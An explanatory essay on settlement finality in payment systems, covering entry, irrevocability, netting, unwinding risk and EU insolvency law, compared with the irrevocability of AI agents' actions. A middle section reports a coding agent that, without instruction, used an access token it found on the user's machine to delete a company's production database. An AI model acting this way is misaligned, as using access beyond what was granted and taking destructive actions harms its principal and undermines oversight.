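# Settlement finality and the point at which an AI agent's action becomes irrevocable

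## When is a payment final?

Settlement finality is the legal state in which a transfer of money or securities is irrevocable and unconditional, so no sender, third party or bankruptcy court can undo it. Payment systems have rules that fix when a transfer becomes final. The recipient can safely spend the money only after that moment, because until then it may not arrive. Central banks and legislators wrote these rules for transfers started by people and firms. AI systems now start some transfers too, and they also delete data, publish text and make contracts. This raises the question of whether those actions also need a defined point at which they become irrevocable.

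### One payment of 100

Suppose Anna, a customer of Bank A, owes 100 to Ben, who wants it in his account at Bank B. A bank balance is a debt the bank owes its customer. So Bank A must reduce its debt to Anna by 100, Bank B must increase its debt to Ben by 100, and Bank A must compensate Bank B for taking on the new debt.

Anna starts by giving Bank A a payment order. The bank checks her identity, her balance and any limits on her account, debits her, and passes an instruction to the payment system that the two banks share. That system has checks of its own, for instance on the format of the message and on Bank A's funds. An order that has passed them all and can settle under the rules has reached what the CPMI, in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, calls "acceptance for settlement". (The CPMI, or Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, is the group of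 central banks that sets standards for such systems.)

The next step is clearing, in which the operator transmits and reconciles the instructions. It may also offset Anna's 100 against payments going the other way, so that one bank owes the other only the difference. Settlement then discharges the debt between the banks. Typically both hold accounts at the central bank, which takes the money from Bank A's account and adds it to Bank B's. The time between acceptance and final settlement, called the "settlement lag", can range from seconds to days.

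In Faster Payments, the British system behind most online bank transfers, Bank B usually credits Ben before it receives the money from Bank A. Ben's balance rises almost at once, while the banks settle with each other three times per business day, according to the Bank of England's 2023 self-assessment of the settlement service it runs. Until they settle, Bank A owes Bank B the money, and every settling bank has to keep cash in a separate account to cover a default. Ben can see on his phone that Bank B owes him 100, but not whether Bank A has paid Bank B.

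### Entry, irrevocability and finality

Someone who asks whether a payment has "gone through" could mean any of three moments. The moment of entry is when, under the system's rules, an instruction counts as having entered the system. This moment matters most if a bank goes bankrupt while its order is in progress. Irrevocability begins when the sender can no longer withdraw the instruction. Finality comes when the transfer has discharged the obligation and nobody can undo it.

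The three happen at different points in TARGET2-Securities (T2S), the platform on which European securities depositories exchange securities for cash. Suppose Anna's 100 is the price of a bond she is buying from Ben. Under the rules the European Central Bank (ECB) describes in *TARGET2-Securities assessment against the principles for financial market infrastructures* (2023), her order enters the system when the platform validates it. It becomes irrevocable when the platform matches it with Ben's corresponding order. The transfer is final when the bond and the cash move between accounts, which happens simultaneously. If Anna lacks the cash or Ben lacks the bond after matching, the platform tries again later, and Anna remains bound by her order even though Ben has not yet been paid.

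EU law requires each system to define in its own rules when a transfer order enters the system and when it becomes irrevocable. The depositories on T2S had to sign a joint agreement to align their definitions, which took effect in March 2018.

In CHAPS, the British system for large and urgent payments, a payment becomes irrevocable at almost the same moment it becomes final. According to the Bank of England's account, which predates the new settlement engine of April 2025, a sending bank can cancel a payment on its own until settlement is final, even if the payment is already in a queue. An urgent payment is final when SWIFT, the network that carries the banks' messages, has stored the settlement response. Less urgent payments settle in matched groups and are final when SWIFT has stored all the messages for that cycle. If a backup system has taken over, a payment is final when the two accounts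 have been debited and credited. The Bank defined each of these finality points in advance.

In Bacs, which carries British salaries and direct debits, a payment instruction becomes irrevocable days before the payment is final. An employer paying wages loses the right to withdraw them once a cut-off time passes on the first day of a three-day cycle, but the banks don't settle until the third day.

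Other operators tie these moments to different events. A payment over Fedwire, the US large-value payment system, is final and irrevocable when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the payment order, whichever happens first. For TARGET2, the euro payment system that has since been replaced, *Decision (EU) 2015/929 of the European Central Bank* (2015) treated transfers out of the cash accounts used in securities settlement as both entered into the system and irrevocable at the moment the sender's account was debited.

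An early cut-off helps the receiving bank plan but leaves the sender less time to catch a mistake. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) leans towards an early cut-off. Under these standards, central counterparties, the firms that stand between buyer and seller in financial markets, should generally bar participants from unilaterally revoking accepted instructions after a set time, because late withdrawals leave others short of cash. CHAPS can presumably be more lenient because it settles during the day and a queued payment has not yet given the receiving bank any money to pass on.

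### The international standard

The CPMI and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of securities regulators, published the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures in 2012. A financial market infrastructure is a shared system that institutions use to clear, settle or record transactions. Principle 8, on finality, requires "clear and certain final settlement" by the end of the value date, which is the day the payment is due to settle. Where necessary or preferable, settlement should become final during the day or in real time.

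The CPMI defines final settlement as either the "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer of an asset or the discharge of a debt by a participant or the operator in the way the contract provides. A transfer is therefore not final if the sender may still recall it, or if it depends on some later event, even one the sender has no say over. A transfer is provisional rather than final when at least one party keeps a right, by law or agreement, to revoke it. For example, a bank may credit a cheque to an account but take the money back if the cheque bounces.

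Under Principle 8, operators should also separately define when settlement is final and when a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled instruction. Each operator can choose the second point, so CHAPS and Bacs can both comply.

Under Australia's standard, whose wording closely follows Principle 8, a system cannot meet the end-of-day minimum by settling the next morning and then changing the record to show the previous day's date. Settlement would have been uncertain overnight, and a participant might have defaulted in the meantime. The Bank of England avoids this overnight uncertainty in CHAPS by cancelling any payment that has not settled when the system closes, normally at 6pm, and leaving the sending bank to resubmit it on the next business day.

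The standard is also narrower in that the Reserve Bank of Australia does not require an operator to guarantee that every trade will settle. The bank tolerates some failed deliveries of securities as long as they do not threaten the wider system. Participants are entitled to know when a transfer will count as final, but they have no guarantee that a particular transfer will become final.

### A fixed record and a protected transfer

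The CPMI's glossary calls final settlement "a legally defined moment". A court can order someone to return money even if the record of the transfer is technically perfect and nobody can alter it. The Reserve Bank of Australia therefore expects the law behind a system, including insolvency law, to recognise that the transfer has discharged the obligation. It notes that operators generally need a reasoned legal opinion to establish when that happens.

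Technology alone does little to determine whether a payment is final. CHAPS payments and Mastercard's net balances both move across settlement accounts at the Bank of England, and the computer entries are much alike, but their legal protection differs. CHAPS is a designated system, so the UK's 1999 settlement finality regulations protect its payments. Mastercard's arrangement lacks that designation, and its protection comes from contract. The difference would matter if someone with a claim on the money challenged a transfer, especially after a bankruptcy, which the European Commission gives as the reason for the EU's own finality law.

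The opposite mismatch is also possible, where a record is very hard to change but there is no clear moment at which the payment becomes legally final. CPMI and IOSCO addressed this in *Application of the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures to stablecoin arrangements* (2022), their guidance on tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually that of a currency. On many blockchains, a transfer becomes less likely to be reversed as more computers validate it and the transactions that follow it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) interprets the guidance to mean that this is not enough for finality, because a split in the ledger or a decision by those who govern it could still reverse the transfer. Another law firm's summary, Hall & Wilcox's *IOSCO and CPMI release guidance on the application of PFMI*, adds that the mismatch between the ledger and the legal position may widen where no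 legal entity is responsible for transfers.

A central bank's engineers can edit its database, but the system's rules give them no right to take Ben's money back that way, whereas Mayer Brown is concerned with reversals that a blockchain's own rules permit. Finality therefore depends on who has the right to reverse a transfer. Technical difficulty can at most reinforce the lack of such a right.

### Undoing a payment and sending the money back

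Suppose Anna meant to pay somebody else. If Bank A notices while the order is still in the CHAPS queue, it can cancel the order, and no money moves between the banks. Once settlement is final, Bank A can no longer cancel under the Bank of England's rules. The receiving bank or payment firm would have to agree to return the funds through a new payment of the same amount.

Unwinding a payment means cancelling the original transfer and recalculating everything as if it had never happened. A refund is a compensating action, which offsets the first payment and leaves it in the record. Anna may end up with the same balance either way, but her position is much weaker if she has to seek a refund, because she needs Ben's agreement and, in practice, the money must still be there. If Ben has already used it to pay his landlord, the landlord's payment stands, because the transfer that funded it stands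 too. Card systems rely on the same distinction. Under Visa's European rules, there is a point after which members cannot revoke payments, even though the payments have not settled, and must correct them by submitting disputes.

### When an AI agent gives the instruction

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools with little human input. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If Anna has an agent that pays her bills, the agent can submit the order for 100, and the payment may then follow the same route described above. Bank A checks the credentials and the balance, so a valid order can pass even if the agent has misread the bill. The payment then becomes final at the same moment as if Anna had typed the order herself.

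There is no such established way to reverse a database deletion. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The OECD incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor, and reports a resulting outage of 30 hours.

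Railway, which hosted the database, published its own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While working on an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a single deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give instructions to the company's servers. The token was valid for the whole account, and the servers carried out the command immediately. If someone had deleted the same data from Railway's dashboard, the company would have waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the customer could have cancelled it during that time.

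Seen as a settlement system, Railway had two finality points for the same action. The agent took the route without a pending state, so the deletion became irrevocable as soon as it entered the system. It is harder to say when the deletion became final, because the API gave the customer no way to undo it but the data still physically existed. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and the backups that the OECD record lists as deleted had only appeared to be missing. PocketOS got its data back because Railway was able and willing to restore it, which is closer to a bank agreeing to return a mistaken payment than to a sender exercising a right to cancel.

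Railway then extended the 48-hour window to storage volumes deleted through the API. In the notice of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" now worked this way. Seven weeks later a customer, whoszsubham (2026), deleted a live project from the command line and asked for help on the company's forum, in the thread *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*. Support replied that command-line and API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that only dashboard deletions had a 48-hour window. The May notice concerned volumes and this customer had deleted a whole project, which may explain part of the contradiction. Even so, a customer who read both statements could not have known when a deletion became irreversible. A payment system that left its members in that position would fall short of Principle 8.

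The system's operator fixes in advance the point at which Anna's payment of 100 becomes final, and legislation or contract supports that choice. A hosting company fixed the equivalent point for the PocketOS database through the design of its software, differently for each route, and could change it within a week. An agent's action also has more moments that might count as final than a payment does: the agent's selection of a command, the server's acceptance of it, the end of any waiting period, and the physical loss of the data. Which of these corresponds to finality, and who should decide: the principal, the agent's developer, the service that carries out the command, or the law?

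## Why do payment systems avoid unwinding?

Payment system operators could in principle cancel any transfer that turned out to be a mistake, or that came from a bank that then failed. They try hard to avoid this, mainly because banks offset their payments against each other and often pass money on before it has arrived, so cancelling one bank's payments changes what the others owe.

### Three debts and one failure

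Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes A 80. If each bank pays in full, 270 changes hands. Netting replaces these debts with the smaller balances left after offsetting them. A owes 100 and is due 80, so it pays 20. B and C each receive 10.

| Bank | Owes | Is owed | Net balance | Net balance without A's payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | pays 20 | none |
| B | 90 | 100 | receives 10 | pays 90 |
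| C | 80 | 90 | receives 10 | receives 90 |

Many systems settle net balances once at the end of a set cycle, which the CPMI calls deferred net settlement. Suppose participant A fails before it pays the net 20 it owes. If the operator unwinds everything A was due to pay or receive, only B's debt of 90 to C is left. B expected to receive a net 10 but must now pay 90, although A was only 20 short.

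C is now due 90, but it gets the money only if B can pay. If B can't, the operator removes B's payments too and C receives nothing. The original debts still exist outside the system. B has a claim of 100 on a bankrupt bank, and C may owe that bank's liquidator 80, depending on whether the netting is enforceable under insolvency law.

*Settlement Risk in Large-Value Payments Systems* (Shen, 1997) describes payments in a system that might unwind them as having only "conditional finality". The sender cannot withdraw them once the system has accepted them, but they stand only if every member pays its balance at the end of the day, or the system can cover the shortfall. This risk is hard for any one bank to manage because the bank needs to know whether every member is sound, including those it never deals with, and not just a single borrower, as it would when lending to another bank.

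Bank B may also have already relied on A's 100 to make a final payment in another system. B cannot get that payment back, so if A's payment is unwound, B has paid without being paid, as happened to the counterparties of the German bank Herstatt in 1974. Many of the day's deals might also need renegotiating. Shen illustrated the possible scale with CHIPS, a privately owned US system for large payments. In 1997 it carried more than 200,000 payments worth over $1.2 trillion on a typical day, and it had never had an unwind.

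### How far would a failure spread?

The economist David Humphrey made the first empirical estimate of how one default could spread in 1986, using data from a net settlement system in the United States. *Estimating Settlement Risk and the Potential for Contagion in Canada’s Automated Clearing* (Northcott, 2002) describes his method. Humphrey assumed that one large participant could not pay, removed all its payments and recalculated everyone's balance. He assumed that another bank failed too if it was now a net payer and its balance had worsened by at least as much as its capital. He then removed that bank's payments and repeated the process until no more banks failed. In his first simulation, 37.3% of the institutions failed after the initial default.

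Humphrey's alarming number comes from only three simulations, on two days of data. He also compared a shortage of cash with a bank's capital, which is a buffer against losses, and left out any money that surviving banks might recover from their customers or from the failed bank.

Later researchers found much smaller effects. *Systemic risk in the netting system* (Angelini, Maresca and Russo, 1996) simulated the failure of each participant in the Italian system on each of 21 business days. When a major participant failed, only 0.3% of the others failed as a result. On an average day, 4% of participants could have caused another to fail, and about 20% could have done so on at least one day in the period. The overall risk was therefore low, but it was concentrated in a few banks.

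Northcott studied Canada's Automated Clearing Settlement System (ACSS), which handled an average of C$20.6 billion a day. She used 231 days of payments between its twelve direct members, including the Bank of Canada, to simulate 1,200 initial failures. Under her normal assumptions, none of these caused another bank to fail. She then tested extreme assumptions, in which banks could use only a tenth of their capital and liquid assets and could recover nothing from customers or from the failed bank. Even then, 84% of the initial failures caused no others. In two of the 1,200 simulations, however, every other member except the Bank of Canada failed.

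Several things explain the gap between these results. The Italian test of solvency was close to Humphrey's, so the difference between 37.3% and 0.3% probably comes mostly from the systems, particularly the size of the payments relative to the banks' capital. Northcott's test was harder to fail because a bank had to run out of both cash and capital. The Bank of Canada would lend against collateral to a bank that was short only of cash. Her normal case also assumed that banks recovered half of the cancelled value from their customers and 75% of their remaining losses from the failed bank. Canada also had a separate, better protected system for very large payments. Because all the direct members of the ACSS dealt with one another, a loss there was spread over many banks.

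Northcott also varied how much of the failed bank's business the system unwound, and found that fewer other banks failed when it unwound less and the survivors shared more of the loss. In the ACSS, a failed bank sends back the items drawn on it, such as cheques, and the survivors share whatever it still owes. With capital and liquid assets again cut to a tenth, but 75% of losses recovered from the failed bank, each initial failure caused an average of 0.153 further failures if the bank returned everything, 0.065 if it returned three quarters and 0.013 if it returned half. If it returned nothing and the survivors covered the whole shortfall, no other bank failed.

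A full unwind was also harmless to banks in the simulation if they could take back all the money from cancelled payments from their customers, but the customers would then have borne the loss. Banks that compete for business may find it hard to insist on taking the money back.

*Systemic Risk, Designation, and the ACSS* (Northcott, 2012) reports that research of this kind contributed to the decision not to designate the ACSS as systemically important. The studies suggest that an unwind is most dangerous where payments are large relative to capital and recipients have already passed the money on, not that every unwind would bring down a banking system. The systems that carry the largest payments are the most likely to meet both conditions.

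### Paying in full or guaranteeing the net

One remedy is to stop netting. In real-time gross settlement (RTGS), each payment settles individually, in full and immediately, provided the sender has the money. If A pays B its 100 this way and fails an hour later, B keeps the money. Shen reported in 1997 that many European central banks were moving to RTGS, chiefly because they worried about unwinding.

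RTGS requires more liquidity than netting, meaning money that a bank has available when it pays. Netting settled the three debts with 20. With RTGS, the banks need 270 if they all pay at the same time out of their own funds. They need only 100 if they take turns, because B can use A's payment to pay C, and C can use B's to pay A. But one bank has to pay first, and each would rather wait for incoming money than tie up its own.

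A could even start with 20 and pay in instalments, with B and C passing each one along, and the three debts would be settled after five rounds. Banks in the Swiss RTGS system split large payments this way, but waiting for money still caused delays. By 2pm on an average day in 1993, they had submitted 95% of their payment orders, but the system had completed only about half.

A central bank can shorten the queue by lending to banks during the day. In the 1990s the Federal Reserve let most banks overdraw their accounts within limits and without collateral, so it could lose money if one failed. The central banks of Britain, France and Italy required collateral, which protected them but meant commercial banks had to hold safe securities that earned less than other assets.

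The other remedy is to keep netting and make sure the net balances get paid. Suppose A had deposited collateral of 10, and B and C had agreed to split any remaining shortfall. When A fails owing 20, the operator uses the 10 and collects 5 each from B and C. All the original payments stand. B ends the day with 5 instead of 10, but it doesn't have to find 90.

A loss-sharing arrangement backed by collateral needs limits on how much any bank can owe, or the collateral might not be enough. It also needs to discourage members from setting generous limits at the others' expense. Shen describes a system in which each bank limits the net amount it will accept from each of the others, and its share of any loss depends on the limit it chose. If a bank fails owing $75 million, a member that had allowed it $20 million pays $1 million, and a member that had allowed it $10 million pays $500,000. CHIPS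 used a version of this system, and in 1997 its operators were confident that it could settle even if the two members with the largest debts both failed. If more banks fail than the guarantee can cover, the operator may still have to unwind.

Net settlement backed by collateral needs less liquidity than RTGS because the collateral has to cover only the net balances of the banks that might fail. Newer designs, such as CHIPS, combine features of both. CHIPS handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to its operator, The Clearing House, in *CHIPS® Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026). The operator also reports that 95% of payments are now final within seconds and that each dollar of funding settled about $26 of payments.

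Economists still disagree about how far to push immediate settlement. In panel remarks published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Du called it a myth that the future of large payments lies in round-the-clock "atomic" gross settlement, in which all linked transfers happen together or none does. Du's reasons included the liquidity that netting saves. An earlier finality point is also not always safer. *Settlement Speed and Financial Stability* (Capponi and Chang, 2025) finds, in a theoretical model, that faster settlement can make a crisis less likely but more severe, particularly when liquidity is already short.

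### The Bank of New York's software failure

In November 1985 a software fault led the Bank of New York to take what was then the largest loan the Federal Reserve had ever made through its discount window, the facility through which it lends to banks. The bank was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government securities for the main Wall Street brokers, receiving securities from sellers and delivering them to buyers. Whenever securities arrived, the Federal Reserve's system automatically took the price out of the bank's account and paid the seller's side. The bank got its money back when it delivered the securities to the buyer.

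In *Discount Window Lending*, Ennis and Price (2015) trace the failure to recently installed software that broke down when it processed 32,000 transactions. The bank reached that number on 20 November, a day of record volume. The fault damaged the bank's database, so on 21 November it could not tell the New York Fed where to send the securities it was receiving. Securities kept arriving, and each delivery took more money out of the bank's account.

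The overdraft had passed $20 billion by 2:15pm and was nearly $30 billion by 8:30pm. The New York Fed kept its systems open into the night so that the bank could deliver as much as possible and borrow from others. When the funds system closed at 2:15am, the New York Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times its total assets. The bank had also miscalculated its position and was overdrawn by a further $1 billion. It repaid the New York Fed later on 22 November, after fixing its computers. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, also put the loan at $22.6 billion in his testimony to Congress (Volcker (1985)), as did the Los Angeles Times' report of the hearing, *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’*.

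Shen describes how the link between the Federal Reserve's money and securities systems made both sides of a trade final at the same moment, so the sellers could keep and use their money. The remaining problem was financing the securities piling up at the Bank of New York, which a loan could solve.

Volcker told Congress he thought that if the New York Fed had refused to pay for securities as they arrived, other firms would have been short of cash, other banks would probably have become overdrawn, and some would have asked for emergency loans themselves. There was a brief test of this the next morning, when the bank ran up another $2 billion overdraft and the New York Fed stopped accepting securities for the bank's account for about an hour and a half. E. Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed's president, later testified that some other firms became less willing and able to transfer securities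 among themselves.

This was a relatively easy case for a lender because the bank was solvent, the fault was temporary, and the securities themselves served as collateral. A central bank could not count on all three conditions in every failure. Ennis and Price also warn that if banks expect such loans, they will spend too little on testing and backup systems. The Bank of New York paid 7.5% interest, less than the market rate that day. Volcker testified that the bank's other transactions with the Federal Reserve happened to cancel out this advantage, and that the bank also had to finance some $25 billion of securities overnight without earning interest on them.

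The fault still cost money, but finality kept most of the cost away from the firms that had delivered securities properly. The bank with the faulty software paid much of that cost, and the Federal Reserve took on the risk of the loan.

### What recipients gain and senders lose

Firms also benefit from finality on days when nothing fails. Suppose A owes B, and B owes C. C has to wait for A to pay B, and B might then not pay C. If B can transfer A's debt to C, and the law treats the transfer as payment, C collects from A directly. C then carries the risk that A will not pay, but no longer has to trust B. C will be reluctant to accept such a payment if B can later cancel it.

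Kahn and Roberds (2002) use this kind of reasoning to explain why finality is critical to trade between parties who deal with each other separately. Finality rules specify when transferring one claim extinguishes another. This reduces the opportunities for default along the chain and determines who bears the remaining losses. In a formal model, Kahn and Roberds (2001) also showed that transferable debt has advantages over a simple chain of credit. A bank balance is transferable debt, and Ben can pay his landlord with it because the landlord trusts that the transfer will stand.

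According to Kahn and Roberds, finality makes erroneous and fraudulent transfers more costly because the sender loses the simplest remedy, taking the money back. They therefore treat the degree of finality as something to choose for each kind of payment. Cheques are only tentatively final, and one party often bears the risk. Card payments are generally more final, and the participants share the liability.

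Card networks also show that a payment can be final between banks while the customer keeps some protection. *SoK* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the banks' settlement stands, but the network's rules let the cardholder's bank reclaim money from the merchant's side in cases such as fraud or non-delivery. Stablecoin payment systems offer no such route themselves, so users have to avoid mistakes or take disputes to intermediaries and courts. In return, merchants often pay lower fees.

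### Does the reasoning carry over to AI agents?

Most of these arguments for finality concern the recipient, or other banks that would suffer if the recipient could not pay. An AI agent's mistakes often hurt its own principal instead. PocketOS lost its database to a command nobody had asked for, and there is no sign that any other firm was relying on the deletion. Restoring the data apparently took nothing away from anyone. Making the deletion final sooner would have protected nobody and could have prevented the company from recovering its data.

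The simulations give this objection some support. The damage from unwinding occurred when banks had passed on money they had not yet received, in amounts that were large compared with their capital. If an agent deletes a file or changes a setting that only its principal uses, undoing the action is unlikely to cause similar damage.

Many of an agent's actions lead other parties to act in turn. If an agent books a hotel room, the hotel may turn away another guest. If it orders a custom machine part, the manufacturer starts cutting metal. Other agents may also act on the result, for instance by buying flights to match the booking. If the principal could cancel at any time by saying the agent had made a mistake, the hotel would have to charge for that risk or refuse bookings from agents. The hotel usually cannot tell whether the agent misread its instructions or the principal changed their mind.

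The hotel needs to know when the booking becomes firm. That moment doesn't have to come early, and many hotels already allow free cancellation until a stated date. *Finality does not exist in payments*, a Bits about Money essay on consumer payments, makes the related point that formal rules give people something close to a "mutual understanding of the degree of finality on offer". The parties can then set their prices and precautions accordingly, even if the payment is not absolutely final.

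The objection is therefore strong against making an agent's actions final at once, but weaker against fixing a finality point in advance. A fixed point can protect the principal until it passes and the counterparty afterwards. Where an action has no counterparty, there is much less reason to set an early finality point. In the PocketOS case, only Railway had an obvious interest in a deadline, because without one it would have had to keep storing the data.

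## What happens to orders in progress when the sender fails?

A settlement system can keep its payments final only if bankruptcy law lets it. When a bank goes bankrupt, a liquidator takes control of its assets for all its creditors. Ordinary bankruptcy law often lets the liquidator cancel recent payments, so that creditors paid just before the bankruptcy do no better than those still waiting. If that power extended to payments inside a settlement system, the operator might have to reverse transfers that its rules treat as final. Legislators have therefore had to decide which of a failed bank's orders the liquidator cannot cancel, including those still in progress when the court opens bankruptcy proceedings.

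### Back to midnight

Several European countries had a zero-hour rule, under which a bankruptcy order took effect from the start of the day on which the court made it. In law, the debtor had lost control of its assets at midnight, hours before the court made the order. This spared courts arguments about the exact time of the order and stopped debtors from giving property away on the morning of the hearing.

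The zero-hour rule worked badly for payment systems. Suppose Bank A sends Anna's payment of 100 to Bank B at 9:00, Ben uses the money to pay his rent at 10:00, and a court declares Bank A bankrupt at 14:05. Under the rule, Bank A had no power to pay anyone that day, so the liquidator could demand the 100 from Bank B. In a netting system, the liquidator might get all of Bank A's orders removed from the day's calculation, which in the earlier example of three banks would leave B paying 90 instead of receiving 10.

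Even under RTGS, a zero-hour rule could void a payment that had settled in full five hours before the court's decision. In effect, every payment was conditional on the day ending without a bankruptcy order against the sender.

### The moment of the court's decision

*Directive 98/26/EC on settlement finality in payment and securities settlement systems* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 1998) removed this risk from systems that member states designate for protection. Under Article 7, insolvency proceedings have no retroactive effect on a participant's rights and obligations in such a system. A country can keep a zero-hour rule for other bankruptcies, such as a shop's, but cannot apply it to a bank's orders in a designated system.

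Under Article 6, proceedings open at the moment when the court or other authority "handed down its decision", not when the bankruptcy petition was filed or when the operator learned of the decision. The court must immediately notify an authority chosen by its member state, and the member state must notify the other member states.

Under Article 3, an order's protection depends on whether it entered the system before or after the court opened insolvency proceedings. Suppose Bank A's order for 100 enters at 14:00, the court opens proceedings at 14:05, and the system settles at 16:00. The order is enforceable and binds the liquidator, even if the operator hears about the bankruptcy at 14:06. But if Anna gave Bank A her instruction at 14:00 and the bank had not sent it on by 14:05, no order had entered the system, and Article 3 does not protect her.

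An order that enters at 14:10 has weaker protection. The system must carry it out within the same business day, and the operator must be able to prove that it neither knew nor should have known about the proceedings when the order became irrevocable. If the order becomes irrevocable at 14:20, an operator that learns of the bankruptcy at 14:25 can rely on this protection, but one that learns of it at 14:15 cannot. An operator also cannot benefit from leaving a notice unread, because the test includes what it "should have been aware" of.

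The exception protects some orders from a bank that is already bankrupt, because an operator processing thousands of orders cannot check with the courts before each one. Without it, other participants could lose money because news of the bankruptcy arrived late. The exception is limited to one business day, which restricts how many such orders can build up. The Directive defines a business day by the system's own cycle, including night-time settlement, so it need not end at midnight.

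An order that fails these tests loses the Directive's protection, but it is not automatically void. What happens to it depends on the applicable insolvency law.

Article 5 bars participants and third parties from revoking an order after the moment defined in the system's rules. An order can therefore be safe from bankruptcy law before it is irrevocable, and until then the system's rules may still allow someone to cancel it.

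A protected order can also fail for lack of money. Article 4 permits but does not require member states to let the operator use money in the failed bank's settlement account to meet that day's obligations.

### Checks before netting and claims afterwards

The Directive opens with numbered reasons called recitals. Recital 12 allows a system's operator to check, after an order has entered but before netting, whether the order complies with the system's rules and whether settlement can go ahead. If Bank A's order entered at 14:00 but breaches a limit on what the bank may owe, the Directive does not force the operator to include it.

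Recital 13 preserves claims that arise from the underlying transaction, for example after fraud or a technical error. Suppose somebody forged Anna's instruction and the 100 reached Ben. A court can order Ben to return the money if the law gives Anna or her bank a claim against him. But it cannot revoke the original order in the system or unwind the netting that included it, so Bank B's balance with the other banks stays the same while the parties dispute who should have the money.

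This division allows the law to protect a transfer without deciding that the recipient deserves it. The operator needs only the time of entry and the time of the court's decision to know whether a 14:00 order is protected. A court can consider the evidence of forgery later, when it no longer threatens that day's settlement. (Who finally bears the loss from a mistaken payment is a separate question.)

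### US netting law and the Lehman default

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) protects netting contracts rather than individual orders. If financial institutions have agreed to net what they owe each other, directly or through a clearing organisation, the agreement still applies when one of them fails. No court or agency can use a stay, injunction or similar order to limit or delay the netting.

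In the three-bank example, Bank A's liquidator could not collect the 80 that C owed while leaving B to claim its 100 alongside the other creditors. The parties would be held to A's net debt of 20. FDICIA's netting provisions have no equivalent of the Directive's moment of entry or its test of what the operator knew. They determine how much the failed bank owes, but other law governs when a particular payment becomes final.

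Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 tested protections of this kind on both sides of the Atlantic. LCH.Clearnet, a clearing house in London, held a Lehman portfolio of interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion. It declared the Lehman subsidiary in default under its own rules, hedged the portfolio and auctioned it to other members. The process took about three weeks and used roughly a third of the collateral Lehman had posted, so the other members did not have to contribute.

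The clearing house's default rules worked when Lehman failed, as did the law that stopped an insolvency court from interfering with them. But the outcome also depended on Lehman having posted enough collateral, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed. The case also did not test how payment orders in progress are treated, because the main task was to replace contracts that still had years to run.

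On the morning of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, the German state-owned bank KfW sent Lehman about €300 million under a currency swap. KfW's systems made the payment as scheduled, although the news was already out, and Lehman never sent the dollars due in return. Finality protects a valid, settled payment even when the solvent party loses by it, so KfW had to claim its money as a creditor.

The result in the other case depended on the precise date the bankruptcy began, which neither side could dispute. After Lehman's parent company filed, third parties paid about 82.7 million kronor into its account at Swedbank in Stockholm. Swedbank wanted to keep this money to cover what Lehman owed it under earlier swaps. In 2010 a New York bankruptcy judge ruled against Swedbank because it could not set a debt that arose after the filing against one that arose before.

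### Three moments in the proposed regulation

The Directive left each member state to write its own version of the rules. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on settlement finality* (2025), those versions differ on many points, including when an order becomes irrevocable and safe from insolvency proceedings. A regulation would replace them with one text that applies directly throughout the EU. The proposal keeps the distinction between orders that enter the system before and after a court's decision, and the test of what the operator knew.

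The main change is in how systems set their finality points. Operators would still write their own rules, but they would have to follow common principles, and a system could get protection only if its rules clearly identified all three moments:

| Moment | Under the 1998 Directive | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Defined by the system's rules | Defined by the system's rules, taking account of when the system received and registered the order |
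| Irrevocability | Defined by the system's rules | Defined by the system's rules, taking account of when the system confirmed the order and could no longer reverse its processing |
| Final settlement | Not defined | When the parties' obligations have been discharged unconditionally and irrevocably, as determined by the system's rules and the law on transfers of ownership |

The Commission considered making all three moments identical in every type of system. It rejected the idea because rules that ignored differences between systems would make those systems less efficient and be costly to apply to distributed ledgers.

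A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that many computers keep jointly. EU regulators could specify that an order enters such a system when the computers record it under their consensus rules, the shared rules they use to agree on the ledger. They could also specify that the order becomes irrevocable when that agreement is final and the protocol no longer allows anyone to reverse the record.

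Final settlement is harder to define. The proposal requires ledger-based systems to guarantee "deterministic and legally enforceable finality moments", but on many blockchains the chance of a transfer being reversed shrinks without ever reaching zero. The Commission would therefore also let the regulators decide how to define finality for such "probabilistic" systems. Treating a transfer as final after a fixed number of later blocks could reconcile the two provisions. If the ledger then reversed the transfer, somebody would have to correct the record or compensate the recipient.

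Two other changes matter for orders in progress. Countries could no longer choose whether a failed bank's available funds may be used to meet its obligations on the day proceedings open. Courts would also report new proceedings to EU authorities and other member states through a central database. System operators are not on the list of those a court must notify, although the legal test concerns their knowledge of the proceedings. ISDA (2026), the trade association for the derivatives market, has asked for changes to how operators learn of insolvency proceedings and to the definition of final settlement.

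The proposal is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve it. The Council agreed its position on the wider package of market reforms on 9 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026). Parliament's economic committee has since voted to adopt the package, according to *ECON votes to adopt MISP*, an 8 December report in Asset Servicing Times. *Build a real European capital market for European companies*, a statement from Parliament's centre-right EPP Group, adds that the committee approved a mandate to negotiate with the Council. The Directive remains in force for now, and the negotiators could still change the definitions.

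### An agent loses its authority at 14:05

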